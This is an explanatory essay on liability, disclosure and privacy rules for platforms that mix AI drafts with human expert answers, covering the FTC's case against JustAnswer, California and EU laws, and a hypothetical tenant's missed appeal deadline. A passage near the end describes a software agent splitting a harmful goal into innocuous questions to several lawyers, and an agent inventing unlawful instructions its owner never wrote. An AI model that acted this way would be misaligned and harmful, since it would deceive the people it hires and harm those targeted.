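Human experts and software often share one chat window. On JustAnswer's sites, the Pearl chatbot appears as the expert's assistant, with titles such as "Veterinarian's Assistant". The desktop page also calls it a chatbot, but a worried pet owner could still take it for someone in the vet's office. It also matters whether the expert wrote the answer or checked an AI draft, because a draft can mislead the expert who checks it, as wrong answers misled some of the physicians in Chanda's study. Being told that a lawyer checked an answer should therefore reassure a user less than being told that a lawyer wrote it, at least when the draft is doubtful.

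Whether escalation is worthwhile depends on the fee. Suppose a tenant has $200 at stake and a lawyer would be right 95 percent of the time. Under the cost rule, the tenant should ask the lawyer when the AI system's chance of being right is below 92.5 percent if the fee is $5, but only when it is below 60 percent if the fee is $70. Both fees come from the lawsuit against JustAnswer.

### The FTC's case against JustAnswer

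In January 2026, the FTC sued JustAnswer and its chief executive, Andy Kurtzig, alleging that they advertised access to experts for $1 or $5 and hid a monthly subscription. The allegations concern billing, and the complaint barely touches on the accuracy of the answers. It does cite a company survey in which almost two thirds of the past customers who remembered JustAnswer responded negatively, mostly about price but also about the quality of answers.

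According to the FTC, customers paid the joining fee and the first month's subscription together, and the subscription then renewed until they cancelled. The monthly fee ranged from $28 to $125. In October 2024 it was $47 for people who came with a car question and $79 for those with a legal question, although either subscription covered every subject. By November 2025 the company said it charged new customers $65 whatever the subject. A tenant who paid $5 to join would pay $70 on the first day. If she noticed the subscription only after the third monthly charge, she would have paid $200, as much as the deposit was worth. The FTC alleges that the vast majority of customers ask only one question.

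The dispute is largely about where the monthly fee appeared on the screen. The chatbot's last message offered a form to join "for $5 (fully-refundable)", and on a desktop that message stayed visible beside the payment form. The monthly fee was in small type between the card fields and a large "Confirm now" button. Earlier versions of the form showed both prices in a line above the card fields, but in about mid-2024 JustAnswer moved the monthly fee into the small type on most forms. Around the same time, it removed a mention of the fee from most of its landing pages. Most customers would have missed that mention, because it was halfway down the page and fewer than half of those who signed up scrolled.

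The most damaging allegation concerns JustAnswer's 2021 experiment with its sign-up page. In one version, the chatbot offered to let customers join "for only $1 plus a monthly plan", and in the other it left out the last four words. Significantly fewer people signed up when they saw those words. In interviews, most people who saw them understood that they were buying a membership, while those who didn't see them were less likely to understand this. The FTC alleges that executives including Kurtzig saw both results and chose the version without the words because it brought in more customers. If so, the company had measured how many sales depended on customers not understanding the price.

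Between February 2020 and July 2024, JustAnswer staff labelled 679,035 complaints as coming from customers who were unaware of the recurring membership. The FTC doesn't say how many people signed up in that period, so the share who misunderstood is unknown. In 2022, about 238,000 customers, more than 8 percent of that year's active users, disputed a charge with their card company. The FTC chose these figures and the internal messages it quotes, and no court has yet tested them.

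The FTC relies on two laws. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), passed in 2010, covers online subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels. According to Yaghi, a lawyer who defends companies in such cases, ROSCA requires sellers to clearly disclose the important terms before taking card details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and offer a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC accuses JustAnswer of breaking the first two requirements. It wants a court order against the practices, refunds for customers and civil penalties.

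JustAnswer denies breaking the law. In a statement printed in AARP's *FTC Sues JustAnswer for ‘Deceiving’ Customers Into Costly Monthly Subscriptions*, the company says it publishes its prices up front and lets customers cancel by phone, chat, email or one click on its website. Easy cancellation would meet ROSCA's third requirement, which the FTC hasn't accused the company of breaking, but it doesn't settle whether customers knew they had subscribed.

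According to MLex's *JustAnswer moves to dismiss US FTC's ROSCA complaint over misleading subscription signups* (2026), JustAnswer argues that the monthly fee, the renewal and the timing of the charges all appear next to the "Confirm now" button, so a customer who completes the purchase has consented. It also argues that the FTC is adding formatting rules that Congress never wrote into ROSCA. The two sides seem to agree on roughly what the page contained but disagree on whether it was clear enough. Gordon (2026) notes in *FTC Lawsuit Targets JustAnswer For Alleged ROSCA And Subscription Disclosure Violations* that the FTC found the disclosure insufficient even though the price was in bold. The FTC also faulted search advertisements that made no claim about price, which he thinks may be a new position.

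On 16 March 2026, JustAnswer and Kurtzig each asked the court to dismiss the case. The FTC opposed the motions on 27 April and the defendants replied on 11 May, according to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026). That report, dated 30 June, lists no ruling, and none appears to have been published since.

In April 2026, a judge in the same federal district allowed nearly all of the FTC's claims about Uber's subscription, Uber One, to proceed. The ruling gives some idea of what might happen in the similar case against JustAnswer. But Courthouse News' *Judge allows most FTC claims against Uber to survive* describes a dispute about how hard it was to cancel, which is not at issue with JustAnswer. At this stage, a judge also decides only whether the allegations would break the law if true.

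### Human work sold as AI

Some companies have passed off people's work as software. Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, found that the company had misled investors about it. Presto had claimed that the product eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the vast majority of orders needed human help. It had also failed to disclose that the speech recognition it first installed belonged to another company. Presto agreed to an order to stop such violations without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine.

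The shopping app Nate promised that its AI would complete a purchase on any shopping site with one tap. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC also sued him. Prosecutors allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app completed nearly all purchases automatically, when the true rate was effectively zero. They allege that contractors in a call centre in the Philippines typed in the orders by hand.

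Both cases were about money raised from investors, who care how much human labour a product needs because labour makes it expensive to expand. A drive-through customer may not mind who takes the order as long as it is right, but someone asking about a medical symptom or an eviction may mind a great deal, because she might tell a machine things she would not tell a stranger. An escalation service can mislead customers by presenting an AI draft as a lawyer's work, or by letting them believe that only software is reading their messages when an expert has joined.

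### Rules on identifying AI and claiming a licence

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people learn this clearly, at the latest when they first interact with it. This does not apply where the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

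The tenant also needs to know who the lawyer is and whether the lawyer wrote the answer or only checked it, but the rule requires the platform to identify only the AI system. The rule matters most when the speaker changes. If a conversation begins with a person and an AI system takes over, the customer first interacts with the AI system at the handover, so an announcement at the start that she is talking to a person would then be wrong.

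Since 2019, a narrower California law has banned using a bot to sell goods or services online with the intent to deceive people about whether it is artificial. A company that clearly discloses the bot does not break this law. A chatbot that persuades a visitor to pay for an expert is selling a service, so a platform with Californian customers has a reason to label it as a bot.

A newer Californian law, Assembly Bill 489, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. Their advertising and their systems may not use titles, letters or phrases that imply that the AI is licensed to practise a health profession, or that a licensed person is giving the advice when the AI is. Each use of a banned term is a separate violation, and the boards that license health professionals can take action. A chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr Lee" clearly breaks this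 law. An AI draft that a doctor approved in a minute and the platform labels "your doctor's answer" is a harder case, and a label that describes what the doctor did would be safer.

The law covers only health professions. A chatbot that poses as a lawyer or a tax preparer falls under other rules, including the general ban on deception that the FTC is using against JustAnswer.

Another Californian law, Assembly Bill 3030, in force since 2025, requires clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health to say so and explain how to reach a person. The requirement does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, so a patient who receives a reviewed message may never learn that a machine wrote it. Chanda's results suggest that a quick check may not be the sufficient safeguard the legislature took this review to be.

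### A notice the customer could rely on

The notice below offers the tenant a lawyer's review at the price JustAnswer now charges new customers. The expert's name is invented. The platform should show the notice before asking for her card.

| Line of the notice | What it tells the tenant |
|---|---|
| "So far you have been talking to an AI system. No lawyer has read its answer." | Who has been writing, and that nobody has checked the draft |
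| "If you continue, Dana Reyes, a lawyer licensed in California, will join this chat." | That a person is coming, with her qualification and place of licence |
| "She will check the AI system's answer and correct it. She will not write a new one." | That she is paying for a check and not a fresh answer |
| "You pay $70 today: $5 to join and $65 for the first month. We then charge $65 every month until you cancel." | The full price today and the later charges |
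| "To stop, press Cancel at the top of this chat. You will pay nothing after the month you have paid for." | How to stop paying, and when that takes effect |
| Two buttons of equal size: "Pay $70 and start a monthly plan" and "Keep the free AI answer" | What she agrees to by pressing, and that she can refuse |

The first line meets Article 50's requirement if the chat also carries an AI label from its first message. The last three rows are based on ROSCA's requirements. The wording on the payment button lets the customer consent to the subscription in the same act as the purchase, without having to find the terms in small type. The rules on subscriptions and AI labels don't require the second and third lines, but those lines would be deceptive if they were false. A link from the lawyer's name to the State Bar's public register would let the tenant confirm the licence herself. If the platform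 hasn't yet chosen an expert, it can promise a minimum qualification, such as "a lawyer licensed in California", and give the name when the expert joins.

A clear notice may not be enough if an earlier message contradicts it. In June 2026 the FTC sued a group of companies linked to Genesis Tech, which sells app subscriptions. Mondaq's *FTC Continues Crackdown On Subscription Businesses* (2026), a legal review of the complaint, concludes that the agency judges the whole path from advertisement to payment. Even a true phrase such as "total due today" can mislead unless the recurring charge is just as prominent. So the tenant's chatbot should not invite her to "join for $5" a minute before showing her the notice with the $70 price.

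A platform that charged $25 for one answer could replace the price and cancellation lines with "You pay $25 once. Nothing renews." That would suit a customer with one question, who could compare the $25 with what she stands to lose. A platform selling subscriptions might resist the fuller notice because it could lose sign-ups. In a 2021 test, JustAnswer lost a significant number of them when it included four words about the monthly plan.

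The answer needs a label too, because the tenant may forward it to her landlord or reread it weeks later without the notice. A label such as "Written by an AI system. Dana Reyes, California lawyer, checked it on 7 October and corrected the deadline" would show who did what. If the AI system resumes the conversation after the lawyer leaves, the chat should announce that, or the tenant may mistake the AI's next reply for legal advice from Reyes.

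## Who is responsible when the answer is wrong

A label such as "checked by Dana Reyes, California lawyer" also gives the tenant someone to hold responsible if the answer is wrong. Suppose she has lost an eviction case and wants to appeal. She asks about the deadline in the chat window of a housing website, which buys its answers from a platform. The AI system's draft gives her 60 days from the date the court served notice of the judgment. Most California evictions are "limited" civil cases, where the deadline is 30 days; the 60-day deadline is for larger civil cases. Reyes approves the draft after reviewing it for three minutes. The tenant files on day 45, the court dismisses her appeal as late, and losing the flat costs her $50,000.

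She could blame Reyes, the platform, the housing website, the company that made the model, or herself. No court appears to have ruled on a whole chain of parties like this, so lawyers would have to argue from cases about separate parts of it.

### The lawyer who approved the draft

The claim against Reyes is for professional negligence. The tenant must show that Reyes owed her a duty of care, that a reasonably careful lawyer would have caught the mistake, and that the mistake caused her loss.

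Reyes would probably argue first that the tenant was never her client. She read a draft for the platform, which paid her, and may never have written to the tenant. But a client relationship can arise from very little. In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a verdict of $649,500 against a firm whose lawyer had met a woman once, for no more than an hour, about her husband's paralysis after medical treatment. He told her he didn't think she had a case, charged nothing, and didn't mention the two-year deadline for suing. The court found that she had asked for legal advice and reasonably relied on it. The tenant paid for a lawyer's check and saw the lawyer's name, so her reliance looks at least as reasonable.

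The same court went further for doctors in *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), holding that a hospital doctor who discussed a patient by phone with a nurse practitioner could owe the patient a duty of care without having met her, because he could foresee that the nurse would rely on his decision. By that reasoning, a Humwork expert who talks only to an agent could owe a duty to the person who uses the result. Many other states require a direct relationship with the patient, and neither decision binds a California court.

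The platform's terms might state that its answers are general information and create no professional relationship. This would give Reyes limited protection, because a court would ask what a reasonable customer understood, and the customer had just read that a California lawyer checked the answer. If there is a client relationship, California's conduct rules forbid a lawyer from limiting malpractice liability to the client in advance. They do allow the lawyer to narrow the scope of the work with the client's informed consent, but here the work was to check the date.

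Whether Reyes was careless depends on the case file. If it mentioned an eviction, she missed a basic rule. If it described only "a civil judgment", more of the fault lies with whoever built the system that wrote the file, although a careful lawyer might have asked what kind of case it was.

Causation is the hardest part for the tenant to prove. In a California malpractice claim over a missed appeal, she must show that she would more likely than not have won. If her appeal had a 20 percent chance, she recovers nothing, even though nobody disputes the error. An English court could instead award her the value of the lost chance, here about $10,000. Since most appeals fail, most missed appeal deadlines would cost a California lawyer nothing, so the threat of a lawsuit gives lawyers there only a weak reason to be careful.

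### A licence where the customer lives

If Reyes were licensed only in Nevada, she could also be in trouble for unauthorised practice. In *Birbrower v. Superior Court* (1998), the California Supreme Court held that a New York law firm could not collect fees for work it had done in California without a California licence. The court added that advising a Californian client on a Californian dispute by phone or computer can count as practising in the state, depending on the facts of the case. Medical regulators also generally go by the patient's location.

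The rules differ by country as well as by profession. In England, the law does not reserve general legal advice to lawyers, so someone without a licence could lawfully check the answer to a tenant's question. American enrolled agents, who hold a federal tax licence, can advise clients in every state. A platform therefore needs a rule for each combination of profession and place, and the router has to apply it before ranking experts by accuracy.

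Licensing also affects how the platform may pay its experts. American lawyers generally may not share legal fees with non-lawyers. In 2017, New Jersey's ethics committees told lawyers not to join a fixed-fee service run by Avvo, an online lawyer directory, because the marketing fee Avvo charged for each job amounted to sharing the legal fee. Avvo closed the service the following year. A platform that charges a customer $25 for an answer and passes $15 to the lawyer would have to explain why the $10 it keeps is not a share of the legal fee.

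### The platform that ran the service

The tenant can claim that the platform itself was careless, for example because its AI system never asked what kind of case she had lost. She can also claim that the platform is liable for Reyes's negligence, as an employer would be, or that it broke its promise. Pearl describes its checked answers as "verified for accuracy", and a company that sells answers that way will find it hard to argue that they are only general information.

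The platform would defend itself by pointing to terms that classify Reyes as an independent contractor and limit damages, perhaps to the fee the tenant paid. Courts differ on how far they enforce such limits against consumers. An American platform could also try a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that has ended many lawsuits against websites before trial.

Section 230 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a person defames someone on Facebook, that person is responsible and Facebook's owner, Meta, is not. The law does not extend this protection to content that the website itself is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing.

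A platform has a fair argument for immunity when the expert wrote the whole answer. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), AOL paid the gossip columnist Matt Drudge $3,000 a month to carry his reports, and a federal court still held AOL immune because Drudge had written them. If Reyes had typed the wrong date in answer mode, the platform would rely on that case.

The AI draft is different because no other person wrote it. According to Reason, former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, believes a company that helped create the content is not immune. Goldman (2026), *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, describes a recent case in which a court reasoned similarly. It refused to protect LiveRamp, a data broker that sold dossiers on people, because the company was partly responsible for creating them. Eric Goldman, a law professor, dislikes the court's remark that a company loses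 immunity when it "shapes" content, a word that could cover almost any editing.

No appeals court seems to have decided whether Section 230 protects chatbots that give advice. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's review, finds that federal judges in California look at what the AI does. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the website kept its protection even though it used AI to moderate posts. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), Meta might have lost its protection by using AI tools that improved or rewrote advertisements, depending on how much the tools contributed. The firm warns that chatbots that turn users' data into advice may not be protected. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, had not raised Section 230 against a lawsuit. Fortune's interviewee took this as a sign that the company doubted the defence would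 work.

Even an uncertain defence used to be valuable if it ended a case early. According to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 when a defendant first asks for dismissal. A platform that loses at that stage has to hand over its records and may prefer to settle.

For mixed answers, the outcome could depend on who wrote the wrong words. If the AI system drafted "60 days" and Reyes corrected only the grammar, the tenant's claim concerns text that the platform's system produced. The platform might reply that the other provider is the developer it rents the model from, but the platform wrote the instructions and the case file, which would probably make it partly responsible. If the draft had said 30 days and Reyes changed it to 60, the platform's position would be much stronger.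 Reyes has no such protection in either case, since the claim against her concerns her own work.

### The business whose website the tenant used

The question never reached the housing website, but the website's name was at the top of the page. The best-known ruling on that position is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The same reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

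To establish negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that relying on it was reasonable, and that the reliance caused a loss. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member, found that Moffatt had proved all five. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

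A business's terms may still protect it when an answer is wrong. Air Canada said its fare rules protected it but didn't give the tribunal a copy, so the tribunal never had to decide whether they did. The ruling is also a small-claims decision, which doesn't bind other courts.

German courts have since reached similar conclusions about who is responsible for AI-generated statements. On 28 May 2026, a Munich court granted a publisher an injunction against Google, whose AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had wrongly said the publisher ran subscription scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that a search engine that lists other people's pages is normally liable only after someone notifies it of a clear violation. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it made claims that appeared nowhere in the linked pages,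 and it rejected the defence that users can check answers themselves. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have recognised liability for AI-generated statements on other legal grounds, and the Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice. The Munich order is preliminary and open to appeal, according to The Next Web's *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words*.

The Munich publisher was the subject of the false statement and hadn't relied on it, so the ruling doesn't settle what a business owes a reader who acts on bad advice. But it suggests that the housing website can't avoid liability by saying that software wrote the answer. The website's better defence is that it told the tenant plainly that another company and a named lawyer were answering, much as Anthropic disclaims responsibility for Intuit's tools. If the website still loses, it can recover the money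 from the platform only if their contract or the general law allows it and the platform can pay.

### The company that made the model

The tenant has no contract with the model's developer, and her loss came only after a lawyer approved the model's answer. American product liability law also generally excludes purely financial losses. People who have suffered physical harm have better prospects. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that dangerous medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In three other suits, over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT isn't a product, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

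In the EU that argument would largely fail under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, so a platform that sells a rented model under its own brand could be liable alongside the developer, and its terms can't exclude that liability.

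The directive still wouldn't help a tenant in Lyon who missed her deadline, because it compensates only for death and injury, property damage, and lost or corrupted data. Her loss is purely financial, which lawyers call pure economic loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA : ce que la directive européenne fera payer aux entreprises* (2026) makes the same point about software agents and notes that JPMorgan makes the client bear its AI agent's losses.

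Suppose the platform tells a patient to take the wrong dose of a medicine and she ends up in hospital. Her injury is a kind of damage the directive covers, but the law treats the AI system as a product and information as something else, and a wrong dose is information that a product generated. The developer will argue that the claim is about information. The patient will answer that a system sold for medical questions isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect if it recommends dangerous doses. She seems to have the better argument, since otherwise the directive would hardly apply to chatbots, but no court has decided this yet. A doctor's check of the dose is a service, which the directive doesn't cover, so to claim against the doctor she would have to prove negligence.

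A developer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be difficult for types of error that developers publicly measure, such as invented facts. Member states can withhold this defence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to do so.

Some EU countries were not ready for the new Product Liability Directive. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing it into national law when Reed Smith made its count, and Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland had no published draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Britain is at an earlier stage. Its Law Commission opened a consultation in October on treating software as a product and expects to report in late 2027.

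The Lyon tenant has to rely on French contract and negligence law. The European Commission proposed separate rules to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over bringing them back, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

### The tenant's own share

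All four defendants can argue that the tenant should have checked the date. California reduces damages by the claimant's share of the fault, so if a jury found her 20 percent at fault, a $50,000 award would fall to $40,000. The argument is weak against someone who paid to have a lawyer check the answer, and the Canadian and German decisions rejected it even for people who hadn't paid for that. It is stronger if she told the chatbot that she had lost "a lawsuit" when it asked whether the case was an eviction, or if she had a letter from the court with the right deadline on it.

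### Does the nearest human take the blame?

Reyes is the easiest of the four defendants to pursue. Her name is on the answer, her licence gives a regulator power over her, and she can't rely on Section 230 or a clause limiting her liability. But the platform chose the model, wrote the case file and set the pace of the work.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, but the blamed operator protects the technology and the companies behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve had stuck open but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled it to close. The operators misread the situation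 and took much of the blame. She also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot returned control to pilots who had little practice at flying by hand at that height. In her account, designers, managers and machines had come to share control, but ideas of responsibility still centred on the person at the controls.

Reyes's situation resembles theirs in some ways. She may have seen only a summary of the tenant's case, and the draft can mislead the expert who checks it, as earlier experiments showed. If the platform's AI system reworded her answer after she approved it, she had even less control over the final answer.

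But a licensed professional has more control than an operator facing a panel of alarms, and the tenant paid for someone who would answer for the result. Reyes could have refused to approve the draft, asked what kind of case it was or taken ten minutes over it. If her approval carries no liability, it adds little beyond reassurance, and she loses a reason to insist on enough time. Courts already reason this way about documents that lawyers file. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. He faulted them for not checking what they had signed and for defending it afterwards, but not for using the tool.

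Elish's argument applies where a person is responsible for an answer without having the means to get it right. It doesn't excuse those lawyers, who had the whole brief and could have looked up each case. If the file mentioned an eviction, Reyes also had the means, because any lawyer who takes eviction questions should know the 30-day rule, so she should be held responsible for what she signed. If the file left out the eviction, or software changed the date after she signed, the platform should bear most or all of the loss.

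The platform should also share the cost when Reyes is at fault, because it can prevent such errors more cheaply. If two more minutes on each check cost $3 and prevent one $50,000 loss in every 10,000 checks, they save an average of $5 per check and are worth paying for. But if the platform can leave the whole loss with Reyes, it has no financial reason to spend the $3. The platform could also have its AI system ask every tenant what kind of case she lost, which would protect all its lawyers.

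### Pay per case, insurance and employment

The experts are paid too little to realistically carry the whole risk. At $1.50 a minute, Reyes earns $4.50 for a three-minute check. If one check in 5,000 ends in a $50,000 judgment against her, her expected liability is $10 per check, more than twice her pay. An insurer would have to charge more than $10 per check to cover it.

Reyes may have no insurance. Oregon and Idaho require lawyers to carry malpractice cover, but most states don't. California makes uninsured lawyers tell their clients in writing, except for jobs the lawyer expects to take no more than four hours. A three-minute check falls within that exception, so Reyes wouldn't have to tell the tenant, who could sue her, win, and then discover that she can't pay. A platform could buy one policy for all of its experts and add the cost to the price. Neither Pearl nor Humwork appears to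 say publicly whether it does.

Whether Reyes is a contractor or an employee therefore also matters to the tenant, because employers generally have to pay for harm caused by their employees' negligence at work. In Europe, the Platform Work Directive may turn some contractors into employees. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site 444.

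Most of the debate concerns drivers and couriers, but the directive also applies to work done online. According to Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive*, it covers any service that organises individuals' paid work at a customer's request, operates at least partly online, and uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. A service like Pearl's, whose software ranks experts by score, would seem to qualify if its experts worked in the EU. A Spanish lawyer whom Parekh and Bell quote expects professional services to face more scrutiny.

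If the facts show "direction and control", the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) adds that how people actually work counts for more than the wording of the contract. For contracts that already existed on 2 December, the presumption applies only from that date.

Good vetting could therefore count against the platform, because assigning cases by score, timing each check, sending control questions and removing people who fail all look like control over the experts. The platform can answer that Reyes chooses her hours, works for its competitors and relies on her own professional judgement, and an Irish lawyer in the same article expects platforms to win many such arguments. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026), the directive also bans firing by algorithm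 and requires platforms to explain how their automated systems evaluate workers. Under that ban, a person would have to make the decision to remove an expert after six errors in 50 control questions. Human review is sensible anyway, since such a test wrongly fails about 4 percent of good lawyers.

### When the client is a software agent

A software agent that hires an expert isn't a legal person, so someone else has to be the customer. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, an Iranian lawyer's commentary on RentAHuman, names three candidates: the developer who built the agent, the account holder, and the platform. The account holder seems the natural choice, because it set the goal and provided the money. In August 2026 a US appeals court considered a related question under the federal hacking law. According to Techdirt's *Negligence stories*, it concluded that a person, not the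 agent, does the "accessing", although it can be hard to establish which person.

An agent can also divide a job among experts without showing any of them the whole. Suppose the tenant's agent wrongly treats her eviction as an unlimited civil case, the kind for larger claims. It asks Reyes how long a party has to appeal in an unlimited case, and she correctly answers 60 days. It asks a second lawyer which form starts an appeal in a limited case, and he also answers correctly. Relying on the 60-day deadline, the agent files the right form two weeks late. Neither lawyer was careless, so the tenant's claim is against whoever supplied or ran the agent.

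Someone can use the same method on purpose. In the JURIST commentary, an agent investigating a person's daily routine asks one worker when that person leaves a building, another to photograph an address, and a third to note which car is parked outside a house. A dishonest landlord's agent could similarly ask one lawyer how a landlord may deliver court papers, another how soon a court rules against a tenant who doesn't respond, and a third when the sheriff can change the locks. Honest landlords ask all of these questions, so none of the lawyers could tell that this landlord means to keep his tenants from learning of their hearings.

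Criminal liability usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, so the workers would have committed no crime. According to the commentary, there is also a gap where an agent invents an unlawful instruction that its owner never wrote and couldn't have predicted. That gap may be narrower in a claim for damages, because courts often ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Someone who gives an agent a broad goal and a budget for hiring people can foresee that it might misuse the people it hires.

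The platform is the only party that sees all three questions. It can require each account to belong to a verified person or company, link the questions sent from that account, and tell each lawyer what the answer is for. The lawyers already need the client's name, because they may not advise both sides of the same dispute. An agent that spreads its questions over several platforms would still go undetected.

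### The record that lets someone trace the error

Most of these disputes depend on facts that only the platform can record. For the tenant's question, the record could look like this.

| What the platform keeps | The tenant's case | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version, with the platform's instructions to it | The release in use that day | Whose software wrote the date, and whether it repeats the error |
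| Confidence and threshold | 0.78 against 0.875 | Whether the router worked as designed |
| Case file as the expert saw it | "Civil judgment", no mention of an eviction | Whether Reyes could have known |
| AI draft and every edit, with its author | "60 days" in the draft, unchanged by Reyes | Who wrote the wrong words, which matters for Section 230 |
| Expert's name and licence status on that date | Dana Reyes, California, active | Whether she could lawfully answer |
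| Time spent and documents opened | 2 minutes 50 seconds, no documents | Whether the check was careful, and who set the pace |
| Final text, with the time of approval and of sending | Same words as Reyes approved | Whether software changed her answer |

On these facts, the platform is in a worse position than Reyes, because its file hid the one fact that would have changed the answer. It also has the most to gain from altering the record afterwards. It should send Reyes a copy of the file and the final text, or deposit a digital fingerprint of each record with an outside party, so that any later change can be detected.

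Throwing the record away may not help the platform. Under Germany's new product liability law, summarised in A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also order outsiders such as software suppliers to disclose evidence, but the presumption doesn't apply if they refuse. These rules don't cover the tenant's lost money, but they do cover injuries and property damage, so a platform that answers medical questions needs to prepare for them.

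It may also need the records for a long time. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), claims under the EU directive can arrive up to ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. If the records include a patient's questions, that could mean keeping medical details for decades in a file that several companies may have handled.

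## Limiting the personal data that experts and platforms hold

A platform that keeps enough records to trace an error also holds its customers' private medical and legal information, sometimes for decades. The platform can lower the risk of exposing it by giving each party only the data that party needs and by deleting copies early.

Suppose Inês Duarte, a 58-year-old teacher in Lisbon, asks a health website whether she can take ibuprofen for two weeks for a sore knee. She attaches a 14-page hospital letter. The website buys its answers from a platform, whose AI system drafts a reply and passes the question to a doctor.

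| Data | Who holds it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Website, platform, supplier of the language model | Her messages about the knee, not last month's chats |
| Hospital letter | Platform, model supplier | Medicines, allergies and test results; the platform can delete the original once Inês has confirmed the extract |
| Case file | Platform, doctor | The medical facts, without her name |
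| Doctor's device | Doctor, and anyone else who uses or backs up her laptop | The file on screen, with no saved copy |
| Reply | Inês, website, platform, doctor | The full text for Inês, and a copy for the doctor's professional records |
| Payment | Card processor, platform | Amount, date and a reference number, not "knee pain consultation" |
| Logs | Platform, and the company that monitors its software for faults | Times, error codes and software versions, not the text of her messages |

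Six parties besides Inês hold information about her. If each had a 2 percent chance of a leak in any year and all kept their copies for ten years, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98^60, or 70 percent. If only the platform and the doctor kept their copies for ten years and the other four deleted theirs after a month, the chance would be 34 percent. The 2 percent is invented and real leaks are not independent, but whatever the rate, the chance of a leak rises with the number of copies and the time they are kept.

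Customers can't easily see how many parties handle their data. According to Anthropic's listing, users who connect TurboTax to Claude accept Intuit's terms and acknowledge its privacy statement, so two companies' policies govern one conversation. The model supplier's staff may also read it. Google's *Chat AI Privacy Hub* says that human reviewers may read and annotate chats after Google disconnects the chats from the user's account, but this doesn't remove a name that the user typed into the chat.

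### What a smaller case file hides from the doctor

Personal data is easiest to cut from the case file, but careless cuts can make the expert's answer worse. Here is Inês's file before and after a careful reduction.

| Full file | Reduced file | What the doctor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Inês Duarte, born 4 March 1968, with her address and the school where she teaches | Woman, 58, Portugal | The chance to notice that the letter belongs to another patient |
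| 46 chat messages, many about her daughter's divorce | Her four messages about the knee, unedited | A remark that she has been drinking more wine lately |
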